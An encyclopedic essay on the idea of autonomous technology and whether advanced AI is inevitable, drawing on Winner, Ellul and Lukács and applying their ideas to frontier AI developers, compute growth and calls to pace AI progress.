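# Autonomous technology and the claim that advanced AI is inevitable

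## What it means to call a technology autonomous or inevitable

Autonomous technology is the idea that technology develops by its own logic, outside the direction of the people who make and use it. Versions of it go back to the start of the nineteenth century, and Thomas Carlyle, Henry Thoreau and the physicist Werner Heisenberg all held one. The American political theorist Langdon Winner wrote a book-length study of the idea, *Autonomous Technology* (1977). It has since returned in arguments over artificial general intelligence (AGI), mostly as the claim that AGI is inevitable. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work.

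The claim that advanced AI is inevitable takes two forms that sound alike. *The future of AI is already written* (2025), by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of the automation start-up Mechanize, predicted that people will end up inventing much the same things in much the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". It focused on AI agents that can do whole jobs without human help. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus among American AI developers that progress may soon have to slow, but that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone".

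Barnett and colleagues expect that advanced AI would arrive even if every company and government agreed to stop developing it, because they think bans only delay it. The consensus that Axios reported does not imply this, since development would slow if all the labs held back together.

Barnett and colleagues make a strong inevitability claim, that a technology will arrive whatever anyone chooses. The worry among the labs fits a conditional inevitability claim, that a technology will arrive unless many actors agree to stop, so that no single actor can prevent it. The conditional claim covers only cases in which one actor changes course and the rest carry on, so it does not imply the strong claim, which covers every combination of choices. Many actors together may be able to prevent what no single actor can, just as an electorate can swing an election that no one voter could.

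"Cannot afford" also combines two consequences of stopping alone: a company loses money and standing, and its rivals then build the technology anyway. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which 1,224 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026 according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is mainly about the disadvantage of stopping alone. The signers wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability without halting development. Someone who accepts the strong claim could want those tools only to buy time, but the conditional claim leaves room to hope for more from them.

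### Technology and autonomy

By the 1970s, people used the word "technology" very loosely. Webster's dictionary defined it in 1909 as the science of the industrial arts. The 1961 edition widened this to all the means by which a people supplies itself with material goods, and everyday usage was broader still. Winner brought some order to the term by separating three things people call technology. Apparatus is the physical devices, such as tools, machines, instruments and weapons. Technique is the skills, methods and routines people use to get a task done. Organization is technical social arrangements, such as a factory, an army, a bureaucracy or a research team.

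In the case of AI, the apparatus would be chips and data centres, the technique would be the methods for training models, and the organization would be the companies that do the training. Calling AI autonomous is much more plausible if it refers to the companies than if it refers to the chips. Chips do nothing on their own, but investors, rivals and a payroll can keep a company going after the people inside it have begun to have doubts.

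Autonomy is at heart a political and moral concept. To be autonomous is to be self-governing, under no external law or force. Immanuel Kant used the term for a will that follows moral laws it gives itself, and contrasted it with heteronomy, in which outside laws, such as the deterministic laws of nature, rule the will. Winner noticed that the word is strange when applied to technology, because the outside law that ought to govern technology is presumably human will. Calling technology autonomous therefore denies that human will governs it, which puts the freedom of the will itself in doubt.

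A technology can be autonomous without any machine wanting anything, so long as the people who build and use it are not in fact directing it. George Kateb, one of the critics Winner quotes, scoffed at the notion that machines would develop "a volition of their own" and make servants of their makers, but the idea of autonomous technology does not depend on that notion. The term "autonomous agent" in AI invites a similar confusion. It refers to a program that carries out tasks without supervision. Even when a program is autonomous in that sense, the technology is not autonomous if society keeps firm control over whether and when anyone builds such programs.

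### Ellul's thesis

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and theologian, stated the thesis in its plainest form in a book published in French in 1954 and in English, as *The Technological Society*, in 1964. Its subject is *la technique*, by which Ellul meant all the methods, in any field, that people have "rationally arrived at" and that have "absolute efficiency" for their stage of development. This is much broader than Winner's sense of technique. It covers science, automation, politics and human relations, so it includes ways of running an election campaign as well as ways of running a lathe. Critics complained that such a broad notion no longer matched the word "technology". Winner thought it matched ordinary English rather well, though "absolute efficiency" seemed likely to cause difficulties.

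Efficiency gives this mass of methods a direction. If the most efficient method available is always the one to use, then choosing a method is a matter of measurement. When someone finds a way to sort mail that is measurably faster, it replaces the old way, whatever custom or religious scruple might favor. People make each replacement deliberately, but nobody decides where the whole series is heading. Ellul therefore concluded that technique "has become autonomous" and has made a world that "obeys its own laws". On this account, its own internal necessities now drive technique, rather than outside needs. Ellul also drew the consequence for people: "There can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy."

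Ellul's argument depends on a notion of efficiency that overlooks a choice, since someone has to decide which output and which input to compare before efficiency can be measured. A farm can aim for the most grain per worker or the most grain per litre of water, and the best methods for the two will differ. Ellul's thesis is more convincing where rivals already share a measure and punish anyone who falls behind on it, as armies do, or firms in a single market.

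Others explain differently why technology seems autonomous. Winner attributes it less to efficiency than to effects nobody foresaw. The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács wrote of "second nature", human-made arrangements that people experience as if they were laws of nature.

### Determinism about invention and about society

Technological determinism can mean that invention follows a fixed course, or that technology, once it exists, fixes the course of society. Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* calls the combination "naive technological determinism", the view that technology develops from an internal dynamic alone and then shapes society to suit. His 1977 book defines determinism more narrowly, as a claim only about technology's effect on society. In its strongest form, he wrote there, determinism depends on two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental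 condition affecting every pattern of social life, and that changes in technology are the most important single source of social change.

Few thinkers have fully accepted that view. The anthropologist Leslie White did, and described culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social systems above it and philosophy on top, each shaped by what lay beneath. The standard objection is that nobody can isolate the cause, because climate, geography, population, religion, markets and political structure all act at once, and societies also shape the technologies they make.

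Determinism combines two claims, that technology develops independently of human choice and that it shapes society, and either could be true without the other. Hero of Alexandria built a primitive steam engine and a wheeled cart that ran on wooden rails. The engine remained a toy, and the cart was used only to wheel a god onto the stage in the theatre. Whatever led to these inventions, their existence did not determine what ancient society would do with them. Conversely, people could freely choose which machines to build, and those machines could still largely shape their society.

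Barnett and colleagues are determinists about both the invention of advanced AI and its main effect, since they expect it to take over virtually all human jobs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has sounded like a determinist only about its arrival. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it.

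A technology can be autonomous without being on a fixed course. If nobody steers it, it might end up almost anywhere, like a boat with no one at the tiller. Evidence that people have lost control of a technology therefore does not by itself show that they could have predicted its path, or that no other path was possible.

### Four meanings of "inevitable"

When someone calls a technology inevitable, the word can mean any of these:

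- The technology is logically or physically bound to arrive.
- Its arrival is very probable.
- No one actor can stop it.
- Resisting it is not worth the trouble.

For example, the parents of a class of thirty eleven-year-olds might be deciding whether to buy them smartphones. If nearly every child in last year's class had one by the summer, nearly every child in this class very probably will too, though neither logic nor physics requires it. This forecast is based on what parents usually choose. Someone who says the outcome is "bound to happen" must also claim that the parents could not choose otherwise.

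The forecast also doesn't show that no one person could prevent the outcome. The head teacher might be able to make going without a phone a condition of a place at the school, but not want to. Ruling this out requires the further premise that nobody has a veto. Even if nobody does, and one parent's refusal leaves the other twenty-nine children free to have phones, the parents could agree to wait a year. Getting from "no parent can stop this" to "this will happen" therefore requires a premise about whether they would agree. If they would not, a parent who holds out may still have good reason to. The claim that the outcome is "not worth resisting" requires a value judgement, for instance that being left out would harm this particular child more than a year without a phone would help.

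Even able people sometimes skip these premises. Winner recounts how Heisenberg, looking back on the discovery of uranium fission, reasoned that if Otto Hahn had not made it, Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have done so a few years later. That is a fair argument that Hahn could not have prevented the discovery. But Heisenberg went on to say that it had all been "so unavoidable", which also requires that the physicists could not have collectively held back. Winner himself commented that the momentum of research does not make outcomes inevitable "in any absolute sense".

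Barnett and colleagues carefully separate whether full automation is inevitable from whether it is desirable. They accept that a reader could think it inevitable and still want to delay it, and they argue separately that it is desirable, citing medical cures and material abundance. They are less careful about what makes it inevitable, which they attribute to "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives". Physical constraints can make something impossible, or force one invention to wait for another. Incentives work through people's decisions, so on their own they support only a forecast of what people will probably do.

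It would be very hard to prove that a technology was bound to arrive. Kevin Kelly, who has defended the inevitability of technology's broad path, conceded in *Progression of the Inevitable* that proof would require running history again and finding the same inventions in roughly the same order. Since that is impossible, the evidence has to be indirect. It is easier to argue that a technology is highly probable, but a forecast about human choices, unlike a forecast of an eclipse, can affect the outcome because people can hear it and act differently. Amodei relied on this in the January essay when he called the belief that AI will inevitably end in doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief".

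### The questions that divide the positions

AGI is awkward to predict because companies define it differently and many writers use another term. Amodei prefers "powerful AI". Barnett and colleagues write about full automation, which requires more than AGI does because it includes physical work. One of their examples is a robot that cleans a room. Evidence that one of these is close may not apply to the others. Frontier developers are easier to identify. They are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, and they currently include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

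Three disagreements separate those who think AGI is coming regardless from those who don't. One is whether societies have ever refused a powerful technology. Barnett and colleagues think they haven't, at least where the technology promised quick and overwhelming advantages. A clear case of lasting refusal would count heavily against the strong claim.

How much the conditional claim leaves open depends instead on whether companies and states that distrust each other can agree to slow down and keep that agreement. Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower gains in capability, but also warned that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

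The remaining political question is how talk of inevitability affects the people who hear it. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. If Karpf is right, does calling AGI inevitable lead people to rule out options before anyone has argued against them?

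## Winner's account of how technology escapes direction

Winner began *Autonomous Technology* by observing that novelists, physicists, biologists and economists have repeatedly concluded that technology follows its own course. The belief is on its face "patently bizarre", since people design, build and run every part of modern technology, but he wanted to know what these thinkers had noticed and how much of it was true.

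Winner starts from the ordinary view that people understand the tools they make, control them, and can put them to good or bad use, while the tools themselves are neutral. When a technology upsets one of these expectations, people describe it as out of control. They may exaggerate, but they have usually run into something the ordinary view cannot explain.

Winner took the term "autonomous" from Ellul but not his whole thesis. He called Ellul's book an "elaborate hall of mirrors" because it defined technique so broadly that no counterexample could count against the thesis. Ellul even treated planning and public opinion, which might seem able to restrain technique, as more technique. Winner thought readers could learn from Ellul without making their own arguments impossible to refute. He also knew that people could use the idea of autonomous technology as an excuse. He rejected the plea of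 Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who partly blamed runaway technology for the crimes of the Nazi regime.

Political scientists usually ask who governs. Winner thought it was equally interesting to ask "What governs?", meaning whether some conditions or requirements determine how an advanced society runs, whoever holds office. For example, an energy minister who learned that the country's power stations could not meet next winter's demand would probably approve more capacity, whatever their party. Winner redefined technocracy, which usually means rule by experts, to fit such cases. He used the word for decisions that any intelligent person in power, with or without technical training, would have to make after seeing the state of the technical systems.

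### Drift

Technological drift is unintended change caused by the unforeseen effects of many separate choices. Winner suggested that "drift" might be a better label than "determinism", because he saw innovations heading in many directions toward uncertain destinations. One of his best examples comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in the Sevettijärvi region of Finland.

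In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the region for fishing trips. Herders soon replaced their dogsleds and skis with snowmobiles, because the machines let them round up the reindeer in a single operation. They no longer had to spend the winter close to the herd, so they stopped, and the tame animals went wild. After that, only an organized team of snowmobiles could catch them. The herds also shrank, possibly because stampedes strained pregnant females. Many families sold animals to pay for the machines and their upkeep, until they had to give up herding. Some herders became wage labourers. A highly egalitarian society became divided into winners and losers "almost overnight".

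The herders who bought snowmobiles had a sensible reason, but nobody chose to make the reindeer wild, shrink the herds or create the new inequality. Winner therefore distinguished choices from adaptive responses to conditions that a new order has brought about. Once the reindeer were wild, a family that wanted to keep herding on skis would have had great difficulty, because that method relied on tame animals. The herders might have avoided this by agreeing early to limit the machines, but only if they had foreseen these effects.

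Some effects of a technology are impossible to foresee, but Winner thought people could have foreseen many of the effects they call unintended, such as the rising noise of cities. He described unintended consequences as "not not intended", because the original plans seldom included anything to prevent them. People expect a new technology to do more than its makers planned. They count on the pleasant surprises, put up with the unpleasant ones and call the result progress. To that extent a society has agreed to drift, which Winner called "a voluntary determinism".

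Drift also causes trouble for democratic politics. In the standard American theory, people who see a threat to their interests organize and bargain. Under drift, they often discover that they had an interest at stake only after they have lost it, and by then they can ask for little except compensation. The favoured remedy in the 1970s was technology assessment, which meant studying the likely effects of an innovation in advance and warning the people it would affect. Winner doubted that more research would be enough while so few people would accept limits on innovation. Even a National Academy of Sciences report on assessment insisted that its aim was not to "curb or restrain" technology.

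### Imperatives and transformation

People who choose a technology to get something they want must also supply whatever it needs to work. Winner called this the technological imperative. Cars, for example, need roads, fuel and repair shops. Some requirements create new scarcities, as when surgeons learned to transplant hearts and there were suddenly too few of them.

The requirements can multiply. Winner quoted the historian David Landes on the industrial revolution, in which textile machinery raised the demand for coal and steam engines. The engines and machines needed iron, and making iron took more coal. To transport all of these goods, people built railways and steamships, which used still more iron and coal.

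Each step in this reasoning is conditional, so the requirement no longer applies to someone who gives up the original goal or finds another way to reach it. In practice people rarely feel free to do either, because they have come to depend on the system. Once households cook and light their rooms with electricity, opposing new power stations seems malicious or mad. Fear of a breakdown also discourages people from tampering with the system. Winner called such a breakdown apraxia, borrowing the medical term for an inability to coordinate movements. One important link fails and the whole system stops or falls into chaos, as happened in the 1965 blackout on the US East Coast.

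The imperative therefore explains why societies keep supporting technologies they already depend on, but it gives much weaker grounds for thinking that they must adopt a new one. Winner did point out that societies sometimes adjust before they have the technology, but the governments that did this had chosen to industrialize. They studied countries that had already industrialized, and rearranged work, family life and institutions to suit industries they did not yet have.

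Things change when they are made to fit a technology's requirements, a process Winner called transformation and incorporation. He told of an opinion researcher who came to ask about his attitudes to the gas company. Asked whether its employees were prompt and courteous, he could choose an answer from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" or give no opinion. Winner had no attitudes on such matters until the questions produced some. He did have strong views about the private ownership of public utilities, but the form had no place for them. He was sure the company would still count his answers as feedback from the public.

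Winner thought that much the same happens when a long-established practice meets a highly organized technique. The practice may serve many unplanned purposes, while the technique serves one very well. If people compare the two only on that one, the practice looks worse, and they may never notice that the other purposes it served are no longer met. This happens while people are designing and installing a system, so asking afterwards whether they use it well or badly comes too late to catch it.

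### Reverse adaptation

Reverse adaptation is the adjustment of human ends to fit the technical means already available. Winner's clearest small example is the American college entrance test, a method of measuring education that became part of education's purpose. Computers scored the test, so it could measure only what students could show by pencilling in squares. Many students spent much of their last year of high school practising for it. Teachers worried that basic writing skills were getting worse, and an official of the testing organization reported their explanation that schools would not value writing if the test did not require it.

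Winner found the same reversal in large technical systems such as power networks, railways and weapons programmes. The people who run them have to plan years ahead, and an independent customer, voter or regulator might upset the plan. They can reduce that risk by gaining influence over the very people who are supposed to direct them. He listed five patterns:

- Controlling the market. Managers buy up suppliers or outlets, use their size to set prices, or sign long contracts that fix prices and quantities in advance. Winner took these methods from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, whose examples included General Motors and U.S. Steel.
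- Controlling or strongly influencing the politics that should regulate the system. Railways, oil companies and utilities did this, but Winner thought the best examples were public agencies such as the Army Corps of Engineers.
- Seeking a mission to match existing capabilities. After the moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle, a new kind of aircraft, trips to the planets and colonies in space. The basic argument each time was that nobody should break up the team.
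- Promoting the needs that the system serves. Advertising is the usual method. Winner did not call the resulting needs false, since people really do have them, but he denied that they arise independently of the supplier.
- Finding or creating a crisis that justifies expansion. Managers announce a threat, such as a foreign power with better weapons, or a shortage. There may really be one, but often they control most of the information about it.

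Some organizations combined these. Power companies spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis.

Winner did not think that every large system behaves this way, or that such behaviour is wrong in itself. He hypothesized that it would become more common as large systems took over more of social life. This hypothesis also led him to disagree with Ellul, who expected the state to eventually coordinate everything from one centre. Winner replied that organizations strong enough to sway their overseers would probably be strong enough to resist central control too.

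### Complexity and the loss of agency

People can also lose the ability to direct a technology because nobody understands it as a whole. In a technological society, Winner argued, each specialist knows one or a few things well and takes the rest on trust. Electronics makes this worse by hiding the connections. When clerks handled a bank's business on paper, somebody had to attend to each step, but a computer carries out the same steps out of sight.

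The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that no one needs to understand the whole. If agencies change their policies in small steps, and every important interest has some agency looking after it, their bargains and adjustments can produce sensible results that nobody planned. Winner compared this to Adam Smith's invisible hand and asked what would happen if it stopped working well. Lindblom himself held that societies can absorb some kinds of change only if it comes slowly, so his argument is least reassuring about a technology that changes fast.

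Winner took one of his cases from the historian Barbara Tuchman. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered Germany's general mobilization. Later that day he heard that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west. Moltke replied that "it cannot be done". The timetable covered two million men, and one of the forty army corps needed 140 trains, with as many again for its supplies. Tuchman pointed to evidence that the army could have stopped, but the Kaiser did not know enough to challenge Moltke, so the plan was as hard for him to stop as if it really had been unalterable.

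Complexity also weakens responsibility. At Lieutenant William Calley's trial for the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the defence argued that he was an insignificant part of a vast army organisation. His superiors said they had not known what was happening in the field. Winner concluded that large systems give nearly everyone in them an excuse. He was already applying this point to artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had argued that a programmer who sets up an evolving program may not understand its limits, and so may not deserve full responsibility or credit for what it does. Winner asked what would then stop such a program from becoming lethal.

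### The five patterns and the AI build-out

Frontier AI developers and their suppliers are now building data centres, and the power supply to run them, on a scale large enough to compare with the large systems Winner described. His patterns fit some parts of this construction much better than others.

The first pattern fits the supply side. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for twenty years from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner planned to restart. In September 2025 the chip maker Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to fill new data centres with Nvidia's chips. Both deals look like Galbraith's long contracts, which remove uncertainty from a market. The pattern fits the selling side poorly, because several developers offer similar models and customers can switch between them.

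Attempts to influence regulation are easy to find. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024, though that does not show that the lobbying was decisive. But some people in the industry, such as Amodei and the signers of the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, are asking for more restraint. Winner's phrase "controls or strongly influences" would cover them too, which makes the pattern almost impossible to refute. A fairer test is whether developers end up with rules that stop them from doing something they wanted to do.

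The frontier developers offer no close parallel to NASA's search for a new mission, because NASA had already reached the moon and they have not finished the task they set themselves. OpenAI's history does illustrate the technological imperative. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit so that it would not need to make money for investors. In 2019 it created a profit-making arm, saying it would need billions of dollars, much of it for computing. Its chosen means of reaching AGI required so much money that it had to become a different kind of company to raise it. This counts as reverse adaptation only if OpenAI's goal changed as well, and people still disagree about whether it did.

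The fourth pattern, promoting needs, fits some AI products better than others. Many people must already have wanted something like ChatGPT, because it spread quickly after its release in November 2022 with little advertising. Winner's account works better for the AI features that software companies have since added to their products without users asking for them.

AI developers' talk of crisis fits Winner's account well. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House proposals that combined warnings about Chinese competition with a request for relief from state AI laws. As with Winner's shortages, the threat may be real. The pattern shows only that the organization giving the warning stands to gain from it. But some developers also warn the public that their own product might escape human control. Electricity companies gave no such warning about electricity, and Winner's cases do not prepare a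 reader for this.

The most important difference is that society does not depend on training more capable models the way it depended on Winner's systems. People could not manage without those systems, so refusing to meet their heavy requirements risked apraxia. A society that stopped training more capable models could keep running the ones it had. Investors and suppliers would lose a lot of money, but essential services would continue. The pressure to keep training comes largely from competition between developers and between countries, while Winner's patterns mostly concern one system and the people meant to oversee it. He came closest to discussing rivalry when he remarked that military establishments on two continents can each justify their growth by pointing to the other, which he called "the perfect circle".

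### Owners and engineers

A Marxist would object that Winner mistook the power of owners for the power of technology. Seymour Melman, who wrote about military industry, made a similar point: men may be captives, "but only of other men". The objection has some merit. Winner often made "the system" the subject of his sentences, as if it could decide, seek and fear, when actual people did these things and many of them profited. The aircraft maker Lockheed, for example, bribed foreign officials to sell aeroplanes.

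Winner argued that a change of owners would make less difference than Marxists suppose. Whoever controls a large technical system must keep it running and supplied, and so will take "approximately the same steps". He saw revolutionary socialism as evidence for this. Its founders wanted to abolish classes and give workers control, but he thought those aims lost their substance as socialist states took on the ordinary work of running an industrial economy.

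The five patterns alone cannot settle this dispute, because a private company would behave much the same on either account. Public agencies are better evidence. NASA and the Army Corps of Engineers have no shareholders, yet Winner found that both shaped the goals that were supposed to guide them. That counts against a purely Marxist explanation, although officials have careers and budgets to protect. Owners still matter a great deal, since they help decide what gets built and who receives the gains. They matter more for AI than for electricity supply, because a company can decline to train its next model much more easily than a utility can shut down the grid.

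Many historians and sociologists also object to the idea of autonomous technology. Some, who call themselves social constructivists, study how technologies came to have the form they have, and find people choosing and bargaining throughout. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) reported that such scholars considered ideas of technological inevitability "laughable". It gave the example of the household refrigerator, which could have run on natural gas but uses an electric motor because of the electric power industry's influence over consumers decades earlier. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* applied the objection to AI. It complained that nearly every influential American who speaks about AI, including computer scientists, presents it as at some level out of control, contrary to the prevailing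 view among scholars.

Winner replied to the constructivists in *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* (1993). He accused them of "an almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice". They could explain why one design was adopted over others, but they seldom asked how it then affected communities, everyday life or people's sense of who they were. He also thought their focus on the groups that shaped a technology tended to make them overlook people who never had a say.

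The snowmobile shows why both sides can be right. A constructivist could find alternatives to each decision its designers made. The Skolt herders made none of those decisions but still had to live with the result. Designers' choices are good evidence against a fixed course of invention, but they do not show that the people affected by a technology have any control over it. Some constructivists could accept this. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, which started from an earlier version of Winner's critique, distinguished a strong form of the doctrine from a mild one. In the mild form, social influences play a large role in shaping technology, but technology still has effects of its own.

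*Prophets of Inevitability* and *Autonomous Technology* agree that no historical law drives technology. The book denied that technological change is a "law-bounded process" and blamed the state of technological politics on "somnambulism", or sleepwalking, rather than determinism. They differ over what keeps people passive. The MIT Technology Review article put much of the blame on prophets such as Kevin Kelly, with his twelve "laws" of the digital era, and urged readers to talk about alternatives and choices. In the book, people are also passive because they depend on systems they do not understand. If so, a better vocabulary would help but would not remove that dependence, which left the Kaiser with no answer to Moltke.

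### Neglect, legislation and Luddism

Winner ended the book with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, which he thought the films had badly misrepresented. In the novel, Victor Frankenstein panics and runs away as soon as his creature comes to life. The creature is gentle at first. It teaches itself to speak and read, and when it finds Victor again, it asks for a place in the human community. It turns to revenge only after Victor, who has already abandoned it, destroys the companion he had promised to make. Winner thought Victor's real fault was neglect, because he had made something powerful without considering how it would live among people. By analogy, the makers of a technology have duties that continue after it works.

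Most reformers thought that technology requires legislation to reduce its risks and share out its costs fairly. Winner added that technology is also a kind of legislation, because it sets the terms on which people live, often for a long time. Yet a society usually adopts a technology with far less debate than it would give to a law. He compared this to the American founders sleeping through the Philadelphia convention of 1787. He suggested that the people who will live with a technology should help design it, and that it should be intelligible to non-experts, easy to change, and unlikely to make its users dependent. Large AI models do badly on intelligibility, since even their developers cannot fully explain how they produce an answer. Winner admitted that his proposals sounded utopian, not least because existing systems were already in place.

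His 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* explains why the timing matters. Winner argued that people have by far the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, because equipment, investment and habit then fix the early choices in place. He gave a similar warning in a 2020 prize speech, published in 2021 as *Democratic Shaping of Technology*, saying that a society that hopes to control its own development must confront each significant set of technological possibilities "with scrupulous care".

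This is hard to reconcile with what he had written about drift. If the important effects of a technology are hard to foresee, people have the most freedom to choose when they know least about those effects. The Skolt herders could easily have refused the first snowmobile, but at that point it was only something a schoolteacher used to go fishing.

Winner proposed a way of learning about technology that he called "Luddism as epistemology." The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Winner instead suggested that a group agree to do without a particular technology for a while and watch closely what happened. The members would notice which habits and needs had grown up around it, much as people giving up a drug learn how much they relied on it. They could then decide whether to start using it again, and on what terms. An office could try this with AI models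 for a month and find out which skills its staff had lost. A group would learn much less this way about a technology that could harm people who never use it, because giving it up would not protect them.

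## Lukács's second nature and the appearance of natural law

Winner argued that people feel technology runs itself because they depend on large technical systems. Half a century earlier, Georg Lukács had attributed a similar feeling to the market. He thought that once buying and selling organize most of life, people's own activity seems to them like a force of nature. He drew the idea from Karl Marx's analysis of prices.

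### Commodity fetishism

Suppose a farmer rents a wheat field for £2,000 a year. People in the district say the field "is worth" £2,000 a year, much as they say it has clay soil. Then the government lifts a tariff on foreign grain, the price of wheat falls, and the next tenant will pay only £800. Since the soil grows as much wheat as before, the other £1,200 depended on the price of wheat and on a law that let the owner keep other farmers off the land, rather than on the soil itself.

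Marx made this point about rent in a passage that Lukács (1923) quoted in *Reification and the Consciousness of the Proletariat*. Marx observed that land can lose its rent without losing its fertility. Fertility only explains why a good field rents for more than a stony one. Neither field would earn any rent if everyone were free to farm it.

Marx called this way of seeing goods for sale commodity fetishism, after the worship of objects believed to have powers of their own. The weaver and the wheat farmer may never meet. They deal with each other through the prices of cloth and wheat, so a relation between people takes on what Marx called "the fantastic form of a relation between things". This is more than a mistake, because a tenant who understands where rent comes from still owes the landlord £2,000.

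Lukács extended the idea well beyond prices. According to *History and Class Consciousness as a Theory of the Novel*, Marx used the word "reification" in *Capital* only as part of a set phrase. Lukács used it to name a general process in which relations between people appear to be things with their own properties and laws.

### Two uses of "second nature"

Lukács first wrote of "second nature" in *The Theory of the Novel*, written in 1914 and 1915, before he became a Marxist. The book compared the modern novel with Homer's epics. Lukács thought that people in Homer's Greece found the meaning of their lives in the world around them, while modern people live among institutions that have hardened into conventions, which they obey without seeing the point. As Moretti explains in *Lukács's Theory of the Novel*, Lukács called these conventions "nature" because they operate with a regularity that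 only physical laws can match. Lukács described them as "recognized but meaningless necessities", though people had made them for people.

The picture of ancient Greece is doubtful as history. Lukács (1962) later admitted that the book generalized from a few characteristics, mostly grasped by intuition. The book also offered no way out. In a 1967 preface to a new edition of *History and Class Consciousness* (1971 in English), the collection that contains the reification essay, Lukács recalled that he was still in "a general state of despair" when he wrote the earlier book.

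Lukács joined the Hungarian Communist Party in 1918, served in the revolutionary government of 1919 and fled to Vienna when it fell, according to his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the 1923 essay, he attributed second nature to capitalism. People were constantly breaking the older bonds that had seemed natural, he wrote, while building around themselves "a kind of second nature" that developed just as inexorably.

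He also noticed that the powers beyond people's control had once looked like blind fate, which people could meet only with faith, but now looked like laws that anyone could study. A medieval farmer ruined by hail could only ask God why, while a factory owner ruined by a slump can look up interest rates and stock levels and may conclude that the slump was bound to come. Second nature is more convincing because people can predict parts of it.

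### The argument of 1923

Lukács's argument begins with the spread of the commodity. Trade is ancient, but Marx thought it had begun at the borders where communities met, while inside them people produced mainly for their own use. Under capitalism, most people must sell their labour to live and buy nearly everything they need. Lukács thought this differed in kind from earlier trade, because exchange then reshapes activities that are not themselves trade. For example, firms need courts whose rulings they can predict. He quoted the sociologist Max Weber, who described the modern judge as an automatic machine that takes in files and fees at the top and puts out a judgment at the bottom.

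The same need for calculation changes work. A craftsman makes a whole chair and varies the method to suit the wood, while a factory divides the job into small operations and times each one. The time a job takes, once a rough average drawn from experience, becomes a fixed quota that the worker faces as a fact. Lukács had in mind Taylorism, the American engineer Frederick Taylor's system of studying and timing workers' movements. Under such a system, the worker's personal qualities look like "mere sources of error".

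Lukács argued that a society of such careful calculators is not predictable as a whole, and an example he took from Marx shows why. A spinning firm can work out the cost of its yarn to the penny. Once a dealer buys the yarn, the firm can use the money to spin more, even if the yarn then sits in a warehouse. Unsold yarn can pile up while every firm's books are in order, until the dealers stop ordering. Lukács described the result as "details which are subject to laws and a totality ruled by chance".

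Lukács thought capitalism depended on this ignorance. He argued that anyone who fully understood the whole economy would have a monopoly, and competition would virtually end. That seems too strong, since a person could understand a market perfectly and still lack the money to dominate it. But his argument requires only the weaker point that firms plan separately and nobody plans the whole economy.

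People in this position take what Lukács called a contemplative stance. They may be very busy, but they relate to the whole as spectators. They find its laws ready-made, calculate what will happen and protect themselves against accidents. Lukács's example was insurers, who calculate the probable effects of such laws without trying to change them. He saw the same stance, differing only in degree, in a worker minding a machine, an entrepreneur facing a new type of machinery, and a technologist asking what science currently allows and whether it would be profitable.

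In the middle part of the essay, *The Antinomies of Bourgeois Thought*, Lukács extended the point to owners by quoting Marx's remark that competition makes each capitalist feel the laws of capitalism as "external coercive laws". These laws consist of capitalists adapting to one another. For example, a mill owner who ignores a fall in the price of yarn will go bankrupt, but the price fell because mill owners, including this one, had spun more yarn than people wanted.

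### Growth in computing power as a law

Forecasts of AI often start from a graph of the computing power used to train the largest models, which has climbed steeply for more than a decade. It is easy to treat this trend as a law and ask only what models will be able to do once computing power reaches a certain level.

A line like this depends on people's decisions to keep spending more. Suppose, in round numbers, that computing power for the largest training runs quadruples every year, and that better chips provide a third more computing per dollar each year. Spending then has to triple every year. A developer that spends $100 million on a training run this year would spend about $24 billion on one in five years. At each stage a board has to approve the money, and investors or lenders have to supply it. If they held spending level for a year, computing power would grow by only a third, and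 even that growth depends on what chip makers spend on research.

Yet everyone involved has reason to treat the line as given. The chip maker orders more factory equipment, the power company plans another plant, and the developer designs a model for the computing power it expects to have. These preparations make the next point on the line easier to reach, which makes the forecast look more accurate. If one developer doubted the line and kept its budget flat, after two years it would be spending a ninth as much as its rivals, and the line would hardly move.

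This is very close to what Lukács described. The forecast of continued growth is about what investors will decide, so it cannot also be evidence that their decisions make no difference. The growth might still continue for years.

The parallel is weaker in one respect. The market for yarn was made up of thousands of firms, none of which could see the total, whereas a few companies account for much of the spending on the largest AI models. These companies follow each other's plans closely and know that they are producing the trend. A town council deciding whether to prepare for more capable AI can reasonably treat the growth as outside its control, but the chief executive of a frontier developer has much less excuse for doing so.

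### Why seeing through the appearance does not end it

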